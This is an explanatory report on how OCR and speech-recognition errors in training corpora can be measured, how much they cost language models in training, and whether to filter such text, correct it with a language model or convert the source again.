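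Whisper's software uses the compression ratio to find repetition loops, but the ratio does not help detect isolated phrases such as a single "thanks for watching", which are too short to compress.

Whisper's compression-ratio limit of 2.4 applies to windows of up to 30 seconds and could be unreliable for a complete transcript. Long texts compress better than short ones because they reuse more words, so an hour of ordinary speech might exceed the limit, while a short loop of repeated text within it would hardly change the ratio. Someone who has only the finished transcript should calculate the ratio for short stretches of text.

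Another option is to transcribe part of the collection again, with a different recogniser or with the same one and the audio cut at different points, and compare the results. Different cuts should expose many invented passages, since Whisper's invented text often changes with clip length, but the most common invented phrases could still appear in both runs.

Speaking rate is an easy way to check for both missing and invented text. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a 200-word transcript of a ten-minute conversation is probably missing most of the text, and a 5,000-word transcript probably contains invented text. None of these checks would detect "fifteen" transcribed as "fifty". Only a person listening to the recording, or a second recogniser that transcribed the word correctly, could reveal that error.

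### Separating layout errors from recognition errors

Once there is a hand-transcribed sample, the next step is to work out which part of the software caused the errors. The character error rate (CER) doesn't help much with this. If the recogniser copies every word correctly but the software joins two columns, the CER can be very high, which makes it look as if the recogniser failed.

Bourne, Simbeye and Nockels (2026), in *The Character Error Vector*, get around the problem by ignoring the order of the characters. They count how often each character occurs on a page, and compare the counts from different stages of the conversion:

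| Error | Character counts compared |
|---|---|
| Layout | The true text, and the part of it that lies inside the software's boxes |
| Recognition | The true text, and the recogniser's output for boxes drawn by people |
| Interaction | The true text inside the software's boxes, and the recogniser's output for those boxes |
| Total | The true text, and the recogniser's output for the software's boxes |

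If the software misses a column, for example, the true characters in that column are outside the software's boxes, and the layout error rises whichever recogniser the builder uses. The component errors do not add up to the total error because some cancel out or overlap.

To turn two sets of counts into an error rate, they calculate:

SpACER = (*D* + *E*) / 2*C*

*C* is the number of characters in the true text. *E* is the sum of the differences between the true text and the output in the count of each character, and *D* is how many characters shorter the output is. If "blue" becomes "b1ue", an l is missing and a 1 is added, so *E* is 2, *D* is 0 and the score is 2/8, or 25%. The CER is also 25%. If "blue" becomes "bue", *D* and *E* are both 1 and the score is again 25%. But if it becomes "bluee", *E* is 1 and *D* is 0, so the score is only 12.5%. The formula gives invented characters half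 the weight of missing ones, so it is a poor measure of hallucination. It also misses errors that leave the counts unchanged, such as an e read as c in one word and a c read as e in another.

Bourne and colleagues tested the method on 49 pages of *The Spiritualist*, a nineteenth-century newspaper. The table shows some of their results for different layout programs. "Crossing" measures how far a program's boxes extend from one block of text into another, on a scale where 0 is best:

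| Layout program | Layout error | Total error with PaddleOCR | Total error with Tesseract | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.00 |
| DocLayout-YOLO | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.00 |
| PP-DocLayout-L | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.03 |
| PP-DocLayout-M | 0.1% | 0.6% | 12.6% | 0.74 |

PP-DocLayout-M appeared to have the best layout and, with PaddleOCR, the lowest total error because it drew a few huge boxes around nearly the whole page. Every character was inside a box, so the layout error was close to zero, but the recognisers read straight across the columns. PP-DocLayout-S, an even smaller version of the program, drew similar boxes. With those, PaddleOCR's output had nearly all the right words but in the wrong order, beginning "THE HANDLING OF inches of Mr. Saul's and Mr. Hurt's hands". Bourne and colleagues therefore recommend using the method together with a measure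 of crossing, which exposes such boxes immediately.

The method is more informative about omissions. The VLM olmOCR had a median total error of 10.6% on whole pages, but its average recognition error was only 0.5% when it received boxes that people had drawn. It had trouble with the layout, and its errors were mostly missing phrases. A builder who saw only the 10.6% figure might have spent money on a better recogniser, even though better boxes would have fixed most of the problem.

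A full breakdown requires the position of every character, which few reference transcripts record. Bourne and colleagues tested estimating these positions by spacing characters evenly. The average error was 1.4% when they used the position of each word, 6% when they used the position of each line, and 132% when they used only the position of the paragraph. People who transcribe a sample by hand should therefore mark the position of each word, or at least each line, because adding positions later would mean going through every page again.

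## Testing what the errors cost a model in training

An audit can show that 5% of the words in a corpus are wrong, but not how much worse those errors make a language model trained on it. The most direct way to measure this is a matched-pair experiment, in which researchers train one model on human transcriptions of a set of books and an otherwise identical model on OCR output from the same books. Any difference between the models beyond chance is then due to the difference in transcription.

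The idea of comparing two versions of the same texts predates large language models. Kocur cites a 2019 study in which Hill and Hengchen ran the same humanities analyses on the OCR text of an eighteenth-century collection and on a keyed-in transcription of it.

### Designing a matched pair

The two models need the same architecture, size, tokenizer and training settings, and they should go through the documents in the same order. The human transcriptions also have to come from the same edition as the scans. If the transcribers worked from a later edition with modern spelling, the experiment would measure the effect of spelling as well as of OCR errors. Transcribers usually leave out running headers and library stamps, so the experimenters have to decide whether to count these as conversion errors when they appear in the OCR text.

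Garbled text usually takes more tokens than clean text, so the OCR model sees fewer pages if both models train on the same number of tokens, and training it takes more compute if both train on the same pages. Equal compute is better for measuring the effect of the errors, since compute is what a builder pays for.

Both models then take the same tests, on clean text that neither has seen. The basic measure is loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.0. Testing each model on text from its own corpus would be unfair to the OCR model, because no model can predict random garbage. If the tokenizers differ, loss per token is not comparable either, and researchers use bits per byte instead:

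bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

A difference in loss or test scores doesn't show how much extra training would close the gap. For that, the experimenters need results at several levels of compute, so that they can calculate a learning efficiency:

efficiency = compute the clean model needs to reach a score / compute the OCR model needs to reach it

If a model trained on clean text reaches 40% on a test after 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and one trained on OCR text takes 10²¹ to reach the same score, the OCR text is 30% as efficient as the clean text. This percentage can depend on the score chosen, because the ratio of operations may vary from one score to another.

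### The talkie experiment

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report a very large effect in a matched comparison. They trained models on three versions of texts from before 1931 and averaged the results over 63 evaluations. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and assumes that "learning efficiency" means effective compute as defined above.

| Version of the texts | Learning efficiency | Compute needed to match human transcription |
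|---|---|---|
| Human transcription | 100% | 1 |
| Conventional OCR, cleaned with simple rules | 68% | about 1.5 times |
| Conventional OCR | 30% | about 3.3 times |

Levine and colleagues round the 68% up to 70% in their text, which would make the middle figure about 1.4. The cleaning used regular expressions, patterns for finding and replacing text.

It is not certain that they measured effective compute. Their chart is labelled "learning efficiency", but they write that the OCR models achieve 30% of the clean model's performance for a given amount of compute. This can't mean raw accuracy, at least on multiple-choice tests. If the clean model got 50% on a test with four choices, 30% of that would be 15%, well below the 25% that a model would get by guessing. It could mean 30% of the clean model's lead over guessing, which would give a score of 32.5% in this example, but effective compute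 fits the chart's label better.

Even on that reading, 3.3 times the compute is a rough estimate, because the 30% is an average across tests. If the efficiency were 10% on one test and 50% on another, the average would be 30%, but the model trained on OCR text would need ten times the compute to catch up on the first test and twice the compute on the second.

The announcement doesn't give the name of the OCR program, its error rate, the size of the models or the amount of text they trained on. The error rate matters most, because an efficiency of 30% would be alarming if one character in a hundred were wrong but unsurprising if one in five were. The only sample of OCR text that Levine and colleagues show, from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, is badly garbled, with Dorothy as "Dor(|tliy" and the Emerald City as "Emerald Cit4". If it is typical, the result applies to the worst kind of scanned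 text that a model builder might use. The researchers promised a more detailed follow-up, but none seems to have appeared.

Simple patterns can delete stray symbols and other obvious debris, but they can't turn "1877" back into "1871" or put two mixed columns in order. Since they more than doubled the efficiency in the middle result, obvious debris probably caused much of the loss. The remaining gap of about 30% would include the real-word errors, scrambled passages and missing text that simple patterns can't repair.

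Extra compute may not be a practical remedy for historical corpora. Using 3.3 times the compute on the same model normally means training on 3.3 times as much text, and the supply of text from before 1931 is limited. A developer who has used all of it would have to train on the same text again, including its errors.

### How errors could slow learning

Garbled words take extra tokens because a tokenizer stores common words whole and builds rare strings from shorter pieces. Cargnelutti and colleagues' token counts for the Boston newspapers, made with OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer, give an idea of the size of this effect. They work out at 292 tokens per thousand characters for Tesseract's output and 284 for the VLM's, a difference of 3%. At the VLM's rate, Tesseract's 50.1 billion characters would have taken about 430 million fewer tokens.

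The VLM's text also has errors and some formatting marks, so the difference from perfectly clean text could be larger. But it would take many times more extra tokens to explain an efficiency of 30%. Unless the text in the talkie experiment was far worse than Tesseract's newspaper text, most of the loss must have another cause.

Builders can also fit a new tokenizer to the OCR text. If "tbe" is a common misreading of "the", it may get its own token. That saves tokens, but it uses a place in the vocabulary, and the model has to learn that both tokens mean the same word.

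Unpredictable characters probably do more harm. Suppose that 5% of the tokens in a corpus are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. A model can do no better than give each of them a probability of 1/50,000, for a loss of 10.8. If an ordinary token has a loss of 3, the random tokens make up 16% of the total loss, about three times their share of the text. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss, so a disproportionate part of that adjustment goes to tokens the model can never learn to predict.

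Wrong words also make the correct words around them harder to predict. If 5% of words are wrong at random, the chance that the previous 20 words are all correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so nearly two thirds of words have at least one error among the 20 words before them.

Errors can also split one name into several. The Oz sample mentions the Munchkins three times, as "Munchkins", "Mui" and "unchkins". A person who knows the book can see that these are the same people, but a model receives three different sequences of tokens, so text about "Mui" adds little or nothing to what it learns about Munchkins. If each character has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a ten-letter name comes out intact 82% of the time, and a sentence linking two such names has both intact 67% of the time. With a 10% error rate, those figures fall to 35% and 12%. Facts about rare people and places would therefore be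 among the first things a model fails to learn.

Levine and colleagues' comparison does not separate these causes. An experiment could do so by training separate models on versions of a clean text corrupted in different ways. For example, one version could have only the names garbled and another only the common words.

### The argument that noise averages out

There are good reasons to expect much less harm. Scattered errors rarely produce the same wrong form, so the correct form should stand out more clearly as the amount of text grows. A large model may also learn to recognise a badly scanned document from its first few lines and predict more errors there, without reproducing them in clean text. Scanned books are also usually a small part of a corpus that has plenty of clean text.

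Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the most favourable evidence in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on about 8 billion tokens of web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% when 5% of the data was random, and by about 1% when 20% was random.

The models trained on noise also did about as well as the clean model on classification tasks. Ru and colleagues froze each model and trained a small classifier on its output for four tasks, such as recognising the topic of a message. Average accuracy with the simplest kind of classifier was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3% for the one trained with 20% noise. The noisy models also had a slightly lower loss than the clean one on text from Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv.

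These results are reassuring about web pages that consist entirely of gibberish. They are much weaker evidence about OCR, because the random tokens formed separate sequences and left the real documents intact. Ru and colleagues' mathematical explanation depends on this separation, since it assumes that no opening passage could belong to both clean text and noise. An OCR error occurs inside a real sentence and becomes part of the context for the words after it. Kocur found that no document in the Polish corpus is mostly noise, so the errors there are mixed in with good text.

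The models also trained on the clean text an unusually large number of times. Their published settings imply about 197 billion training tokens, or roughly 25 passes over the data. With 20% noise, a model would still have trained on each clean document about 20 times. Losing five repetitions of a document is much less serious than having only a damaged copy of it.

In another run, Ru and colleagues made the noise patterned, and so easier to learn, by drawing the random tokens from a narrow band of the vocabulary. The loss on clean text was lower than with the same amount of evenly spread noise, but the average accuracy of the simplest classifier fell to 69.8%. The drop almost disappeared with a more complex classifier, so it may be an artifact of the test. Even so, the result is a reason to measure more than loss, especially since OCR errors also have patterns.

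### Damage inside the documents

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, came closer to OCR errors by damaging the documents themselves. They replaced half the tokens with random ones in between 0% and 50% of their web text samples. They then trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens in a single pass through the data, with three runs for each combination of size and noise level.

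They then fitted a formula to the loss *L*. For a fixed model size, it is:

*L* = *B* / (*D*^β × *Q*^γ) + *E*

*D* is the number of training tokens, *Q* is the share of undamaged samples, and *E* is the part of the loss that more or better data would not remove. The fitted exponents were about 0.396 for β and 0.401 for γ. Because γ is well below 1, Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models are robust to moderate corruption.

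The same numbers support a less optimistic conclusion. To find out how much clean data would give the same loss, one has to set *D*^β × *Q*^γ equal to the same expression with *Q* = 1:

equivalent clean data = *D* × *Q*^(γ/β)

The ratio γ/β is about 1.01, so the equivalent amount of clean data falls almost exactly in proportion to *Q*. If half the samples are damaged, the model learns about as much as it would from half the data. Only a quarter of all tokens are wrong in that case, because half the tokens in the damaged samples are still correct. The model seems to have learned almost nothing from those correct tokens, which fits the idea that errors make the text around them less useful.

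The formula also shows that a small rise in loss can match the effect of training on much less text. With 10 billion tokens, damaging half the samples raises the predicted loss from about 3.60 to 3.65, or 1.4%. The formula predicts the same loss for a model trained on half as much clean text. The 1% rise reported by Ru and colleagues could likewise correspond to a substantial amount of training, but it is hard to convert into an amount of text because they passed over their data repeatedly.

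A model can eventually learn the right pattern from noisy text because the errors average out over enough examples. But it may need more examples than it would with clean text, just as an unreliable thermometer gives a good average only after many readings. This resolves most of the apparent conflict between the random-noise studies and the talkie experiment.

Some of the harm from these errors would remain even with unlimited text. If 5% of the words throughout a corpus were wrong and the errors were unpredictable, a model would predict the corpus best by reserving 5% of the probability for errors. On clean text, this reserve adds about 0.05 to the loss for each word. A model also trained on clean documents can learn when to drop the reserve, but one trained only on scans may not.

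Both studies used random tokens, which are an imperfect stand-in for OCR errors. A person can still read "tbe" as "the", and a model that sees it often enough can learn to treat the two as the same word. That would make a typical OCR error less harmful than a random token. On the other hand, Subramanyam and colleagues left at least half of their samples untouched, whereas a collection of bad scans may have hardly any clean pages.

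### Models trained mostly on scans

Working models also give some reason to doubt that OCR errors matter much. Talkie and TypewriterLM can both hold conversations, and Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM almost entirely on scanned books (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Lowry-Duda and colleagues add that the Harvard books were a source of long documents in a later stage of training K2-V2, a modern reasoning model.

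TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained for about 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with OCR quality scores above 92, rejoined split words, and dropped fragments full of capitals or symbols. The result shows that filtered OCR text can produce a usable model, but nobody trained the same model on clean copies of the same books to measure the effect of the remaining errors.

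Comparing TypewriterLM with other models cannot fill that gap. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 27.9% and GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.55 billion parameters, scored 28.2%. Most of the questions have four choices, so both models are only a few points above guessing, though Luo and colleagues take the result as a sign of real reasoning ability. With both scores so close to chance, their similarity is weak evidence about the effects of OCR.

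TypewriterLM did much worse than GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Luo and colleagues suspected that the test's modern language, rather than bad scans, was to blame. They kept passages about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a language model rewrite 2,048 of them in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

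| Model | Timeless topics, modern wording | Timeless topics, old wording |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |

The gap between TypewriterLM and GPT-2 XL shrank from 12 points to about one. Most of TypewriterLM's apparent weakness came from a difference in style between its training text and the test. TypewriterLM is more than four times as large as GPT-2 XL, so it performs worse for its size, but differences in subject matter and the amount of text could explain that just as well as OCR errors.

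Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a "modern twin" that they trained on web text with the same architecture and compute. Talkie did worse on average, though about as well on language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that a person in 1930 could not have answered roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR and a different range of subjects account for the rest, but the comparison can't separate these causes because the two models were trained on different texts.

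### A matched comparison on modern PDFs

Old books are an extreme case, and most of the converted text in a modern corpus comes from newer documents. Ai2 ran a test on newer documents, using academic papers. It took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had finished its main pretraining and trained it on another 50 billion tokens of papers while lowering the learning rate to zero. Ai2 did this with two versions of the text from the same PDFs, one converted with the older tool GROBID and some clean-up rules, and the other with the VLM olmOCR.

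The average score on six tests was 53.9 with the GROBID text and 55.2 with the olmOCR text. Better conversion seems to have helped, but most of the gain came from one test, where the score rose from 57.4 to 62.6. Scores on the other five changed by between −0.3 and +1.4 points, with an average gain of 0.4 points.

This effect can't be compared directly with talkie's 30% because the two numbers have different units. The OLMo model had also acquired most of its knowledge before training on either version, whereas Levine and colleagues compared models trained on the historical texts. Ai2's comparison also reflects more than wrong characters. GROBID handles tables and formulas badly, so the olmOCR text probably contained information that the GROBID text lacked or had scrambled.

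In a large general corpus, the total harm from conversion errors also depends on what share of the text was converted. OCR text from PDFs made up 13.6% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. If each of those tokens were worth 70% of a clean one, and the values added up, the mix would lose about 4% of its value. If each were worth 30%, the loss would be nearly 10%. The real loss is probably smaller, because the text came from a recent VLM rather than conventional OCR. A builder with a few scanned books among trillions of web tokens can therefore worry much less about average performance than the developers of talkie. But clean web text won't teach the model facts that appear only in those books.

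### Errors in training and errors in a prompt

Some studies of OCR noise and language models give an already trained model a badly scanned document and ask questions about it, so they don't measure the effect of errors in training data. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) describes one such test, with 513 questions about 83 English paragraphs. Gemma-2 27B, an open model from Google, did better with the correct text than with either the raw OCR or a version that a language model had corrected, so the correction had not fully removed the effect of the errors.

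That matters to anyone who uses a chatbot to search an archive, but it says nothing about what Gemma would have learned from scans. The model could misread a garbled name in a prompt even if its training text had been perfect. A complete experiment would test both models from a matched pair on both kinds of text:

| Training text | Text in the test | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | The baseline |
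| OCR | Clean | The cost of errors in training |
| Clean | OCR | The cost of errors in the prompt |
| OCR | OCR | Whether training on errors helps a model read them |

OCR errors could even improve a model in one way while harming it in another. A model trained on thousands of garbled words may be better at working out what a scanned letter says, but have learned less from each book. A developer who tested it only on scanned documents might then conclude that the errors were harmless or useful.

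The percentages for print should not be applied to speech. Speech recognisers mostly write correctly spelled words, so their errors create few extra tokens and no strings of stray symbols, the kind of damage that simple cleaning removed in the talkie experiment. But a wrong name still separates a fact from the person it concerns, and nothing in a fluent invented sentence marks it as false. Speech recognition errors could do less harm on average than bad OCR, but just as much harm to what the model learns about particular facts.

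To make a matched pair for speech, the researchers would need recordings with careful, verbatim human transcripts, and would run the recordings through a recogniser such as Whisper to make the second version. If the human transcripts were tidied-up captions, the model trained on them would differ from the other model in style as well as in accuracy. To find out whether recognition errors make a model worse at a dialect, the researchers would also need enough speech from each dialect group to train and test on separately, with the same number of words from every group.

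## Choosing whether to discard, correct or convert again

A builder who finds errors in converted text has five options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive: cleaning the text with fixed patterns, dropping bad lines, dropping bad documents, correcting the text with a language model, and running a newer recogniser on the original scan or recording. The first four use only the converted text. The order of the last two can reverse, because running a large language model over a corpus can cost more than running a small recogniser over the scans.

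### Cleaning with patterns

A cleaning script deletes or replaces text that matches fixed patterns. It is the natural first step because it costs almost nothing to run on ordinary processors and, in the talkie experiment, it more than doubled the learning efficiency of OCR text.

A replacement is safe if the wrong form is never a correct word, so changing every "tbe" to "the" does almost no harm. Changing every "fame" to "same" fixes errors in books printed with the long s, but also turns "fame and fortune" into "same and fortune". Pattern replacement therefore works only on stray fragments and nonsense words.

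Deleting boilerplate usually removes little text. In the Polish corpus, Kocur's script deleted lines with watermarks, web addresses or page numbers, which made up 0.3% of the bytes. It removed another 3.5% by tidying spaces and rejoining broken lines.

### Dropping lines

The same script dropped any line of four or more words in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. "Wheat rose to 8.40" passes because three of its four words consist of letters, but "Wheat 8.40 8.60 9.10" and "12 May 1871 Warsaw" both fail.

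Cleaning removed 16.1% of the bytes, and this rule accounts for 12.3 of those percentage points. The lines it dropped held 52% of the digits in the text. Some of those digits were probably noise from bad scans, but Kocur notes that tables, price lists and dated lines also became scarcer. A model trained on the remaining text would get plenty of commentary on the grain trade but far fewer of the prices.

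The rule also weakened a later search for dates too late for the corpus. That search covered only the remaining text, and the dropped lines had held 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. Mixed columns, however, passed the rule easily.

Kocur could measure these losses only because the originally downloaded text still existed for 91.3% of the Internet Archive documents. A builder who overwrites the raw text can't find out later what a rule removed. Moving the dropped lines to a separate file would take some storage but keep the option of converting the tables properly.

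### Dropping documents or using them less

Builders can also score each document and drop those below a threshold. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues removed documents with a word-frequency likelihood score below −20. If the score averages natural logarithms, −20 corresponds to a word that occurs about once in 500 million words, so a document has to be badly garbled to score below that.

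This filter and other cleaning shrank the collection's pre-1929 books by 37%, from 73.8 to 46.3 gigabytes, although only 9% of the books were removed. If missing books explained the whole loss, they would have averaged about 2.2 megabytes each, four times the average for the collection. It seems more likely that much of the loss came from inside the remaining books, where the builders used patterns to delete page numbers and other repetitive text. The totals also reflect a toxicity filter, so they don't show how much OCR damage the likelihood filter removed.

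A sensible-looking threshold can discard valuable books. Kocur checked that documents were in Polish by measuring their share of very common words. A minimum of 5% would have discarded 373 files, including Orgelbrand's encyclopedia, which Kocur considers the densest available source of nineteenth-century Polish knowledge. The final minimum was 3%. Another test required letters to make up at least 60% of a document's characters. Prose scored 75% to 80%, but tables, indexes and failed scans all scored about 30%, so the test could not distinguish usable tables and indexes from failed scans.

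Dropping documents also works poorly if the errors are spread evenly across documents. In the Polish corpus, removing every document in which more than 5% of words look damaged would cut 2.1% of the scanned text, and a 3% limit would cut 13.3%. If the documents above the 3% limit average 4% damaged words, removing them would lower the overall rate only from 1.83% to about 1.5%. Kocur kept the documents and published each one's rate so users can choose their own limit.

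A less drastic option is to keep a source but use less of it. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of their larger sources and gave more weight to those whose models scored well on general tests. In the main stage of a trillion-token training run, they used the research papers six times, the pre-1929 books once, and only a quarter of the text from the Library of Congress books and the Biodiversity Heritage Library, both of which came as OCR text. The weights are a poor measure of OCR quality, though, because a model trained on old natural-history books would do badly on tests of modern common sense even if the OCR were perfect.

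Whether to drop a document depends on what could replace it. A developer with trillions of tokens of web text can replace a bad scan with a clean page without any real loss, but one whose model is trained only on text from one historical period may have no substitute. As with dialect speech, a single threshold can also remove much more from some groups than from others.

### Correcting the text with a language model

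In post-correction, a language model receives the converted text, sometimes with its language and date, and returns a repaired version. This takes far more compute than filtering because the model regenerates every word, including the correct ones.

Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, tested seven models on 200 passages from eighteenth-century English books and 200 from old Finnish newspapers. The character error rate (CER) averaged 7% in the English collection and 9% in the Finnish one. The table shows the average change in CER for three of the models:

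| Model | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1% lower | 11.9% lower |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.7% lower | 47.0% higher |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.6% lower | 19.1% higher |

Llama 3.1 70B was the best open model for English. Every open model made the Finnish text worse, and Kanerva and colleagues concluded that none was of practical use for Finnish. They were not surprised, since none of the open models officially supported the language.

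The English results also depended on details of the set-up. Llama usually added comments, such as a list of its corrections, and if the researchers left these in, it raised the CER by 53.6% instead of lowering it. Results were notably worse for pieces of 50 to 100 words than for longer ones. Corrections were also weaker at the start of a piece, where the model lacked the preceding words. At one kind of boundary between pieces, Llama removed 29.1% of the errors in the ten words before the boundary but only 9.8% in the ten words after it. Supplying the previous piece as context raised the 9.8% to about 21%.

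The scoring treated the long s as an ordinary s and the Finnish w as a v, so GPT-4o was not penalised for modernising these letters. Without this allowance, its improvement on English would have fallen to 34.9%, and its Finnish corrections would have scored 10.1% worse than the uncorrected text. Kanerva and colleagues also excluded 8.6% of the English pages because the OCR and the human transcription did not match well enough, often because text was missing or in the wrong order. The results therefore apply only to pages that a text-only method has some chance of repairing.

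### How much better correction has become

Specialised models now do much better than this. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with English, French and German texts from the seventeenth to the twentieth century. The uncorrected text had an error rate of 2.26%, by a measure close to CER. The winning system, from the French National Library and Mistral AI, reduced this to 0.50%.

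The winners further trained a 24-billion-parameter model on about 80 billion tokens, including the library's documents from before 1900, and then on about 10,000 examples of damaged and correct text. A checking step flagged suspicious corrections and made the model try again up to three times, which lowered the share of flagged outputs from 42% to 6%. Few builders could afford to do all this for one collection, but they could reuse such a model if its makers released it.

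Correction helped most on the text with the most errors. The best system lowered the error rate from 5.46% to 0.82% on the noisiest German books, but only from 0.40% to 0.29% on the cleanest. Ehrmann and colleagues describe unnecessary changes to nearly clean text as a recurring problem. One team that only prompted a small model improved most of the French passages, yet the average error rate rose from 1.76% to 1.85%, so a few passages must have become much worse. The scoring ignored capitals and punctuation, and the organisers had removed documents with error rates above 15%.

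Results from ordinary prompted models are still mixed. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), a study of historical newspapers, reduced the character error rate to 1.53% with its best combination of OCR and correction, but found that smaller models tended to add text instead of repairing it. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, correction made every pipeline's output worse. In one case, the model replaced the correct Latin word "possessores" with the Spanish "poseedores".

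Correction can also work for speech. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) tested it on West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers, in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* They gave each language model the speech recogniser's five best guesses for a sentence and asked for the most probable transcript. GPT-5.1 lowered the word error rate (WER) on a public test set from 13.5% to 8.9%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, raised the rate slightly, and after extra training on Frisian it lowered the rate only to 13.4%.

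The public sentences might have been in GPT-5.1's training data, so Hao and colleagues made new recordings of sentences that were not available online. The model's corrections reduced the WER on these from 21.1% to 13.8%, a similar proportional drop, which is good evidence that it was correcting the text and not just reproducing memorized sentences. But the new recordings came from only four speakers, all men.

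The method also depends on having several guesses for each sentence, and many builders keep only the final transcript. Always picking the best of the five guesses would have given a WER of 9.6% on the public set and 18.0% on the new one. GPT-5.1 did better than that, partly by combining information from several guesses. A builder with only the final transcript should probably expect a smaller improvement.

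### How correction hides errors

A corrector that works only from the recogniser's output has no other evidence of what was on the page. If the recogniser turns both 1871 and 1877 into "187?", the corrector can only infer the last digit from the surrounding sentence. If the sentence gives no clue, the corrector can either leave the question mark or insert a plausible year that may be wrong.

Pleias' *Post-OCR-Correction* (2024) presents a billion words of automatically corrected newspapers and books in French, English, German and Italian. One newspaper article from 1890 is very well restored on the whole, but the correction changed the time of a fire from "At 2M : this morning" to 2:30. Anyone who saw "2M" would have known that the time was damaged, but the corrected version gives no sign that the minutes are a guess.

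In a much worse example, a model correcting a badly garbled New York article from 1853 rewrote it in French. The original seems to describe a volume of four hundred and some pages, but the French version describes a volume of "four and a half hours" containing eight pages. It also kept two wrong dates from the OCR text, 1861 and 1862, which a reader could have caught from the date of the newspaper. Pleias found this switching of languages common with general-purpose models and much rarer in its own dataset, and advised against using the corrected text directly at that stage.

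Correction can make the remaining errors harder to detect. Suppose a page has 100 garbled words, and a corrector restores 85, leaves five garbled and turns ten into wrong but real words. The page now has 15 wrong words, an 85% reduction. A spelling check misses the ten real words, two thirds of the remaining errors, so the reduction appears to be 95%.

Correction can also turn scattered errors into repeated ones. A recogniser might misread the surname Perera as "Pcrera" on one page and "Perexa" on another. If a language model changes both to the more common Pereira, the corpus will consistently contain the wrong name instead of a few harmless misspellings.

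In the Frisian study, GPT-5.1 fixed 1,751 word errors on the public test set and introduced 422, or about one new error for every four it fixed. The new errors made up a sixth of all those that remained. Correction at that rate is clearly worthwhile for a general corpus, but whether it suits a corpus used to study names and dates depends on which words changed, and the study did not break the errors down that way.

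### Undoing doubtful corrections

One defence is to let a model rewrite the whole passage and then undo the doubtful changes. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (Fonseca Cacho, 2026) aligns the rewritten text with the OCR text, splits the differences into blocks, and uses a small second model (0.6 billion parameters) to accept or reject each block. Rejected blocks revert to the OCR text.

Asking a model to replace only the errors already found can make the text worse. Fonseca Cacho gave an 8-billion-parameter model the exact location of every error, and the error rate rose from 2.75% to 5.62%. When the same model rewrote the whole passage instead, undoing every change outside the known errors gave a better result than keeping all the changes.

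On the competition's test sets, the trained version of the checker lowered the error rates of all five models in the main test by 0.26 to 0.44 percentage points. But when Fonseca Cacho applied it to the winning entry, the error rate rose from 0.50% to 0.65%, so a small checker can evidently add errors when the corrector is better than it is.

A stricter rule would reject any correction that changes a digit or a name unless a second source supports it. This would leave some errors that a good model could have fixed, but they would stay visible.

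### When converting again works better

Converting again means running a newer recogniser on the original scan or recording. This can recover text that correction cannot, such as a column the first program missed, and can use the faint marks that distinguish a 1 from a 7. It is also the only real remedy for mixed columns, such as those in the nine Polish passages that Kocur could not correct without the page images.

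In *Bootstrapping AI*, Backer and Hyman (2025) compared the two approaches on 1,000 letters from the office of Samuel Gompers, an American union leader. The scans are good, but the letters themselves are poor office copies. Volunteers had already transcribed the letters, so the researchers had a reference.

| Method | Average WER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 35.6% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o correcting Tesseract's text | 20.3% | 7.6% |
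| GPT-4o reading the image | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.2 reading the image | 10.2% | 6.4% |

On a typical letter, converting the image again was only slightly better than correcting the text. The difference in averages was much larger, which suggests that converting again helped most on the letters where Tesseract had failed badly. A builder could therefore save money by converting only the worst pages again, as long as the audit can find them.

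The computing needed to convert old collections again has become cheap. At one dollar per thousand pages, which is within the range of the FineBooks models, converting 180,000 books of 300 pages each would cost $54,000. Many people who work with these collections nevertheless regard re-conversion as too expensive. For libraries, this concern is reasonable, since most institutions, according to Ehrmann and colleagues, cannot sustain the infrastructure, funding and coordination needed to reprocess millions of pages.

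Correcting text may take more computing than converting the source again. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per model parameter, so a corrector with 70 billion parameters does about 23 times as much work per token as a recogniser with 3 billion. The recogniser also has to process the image, but this step would have to increase its work many times over to make up the difference.

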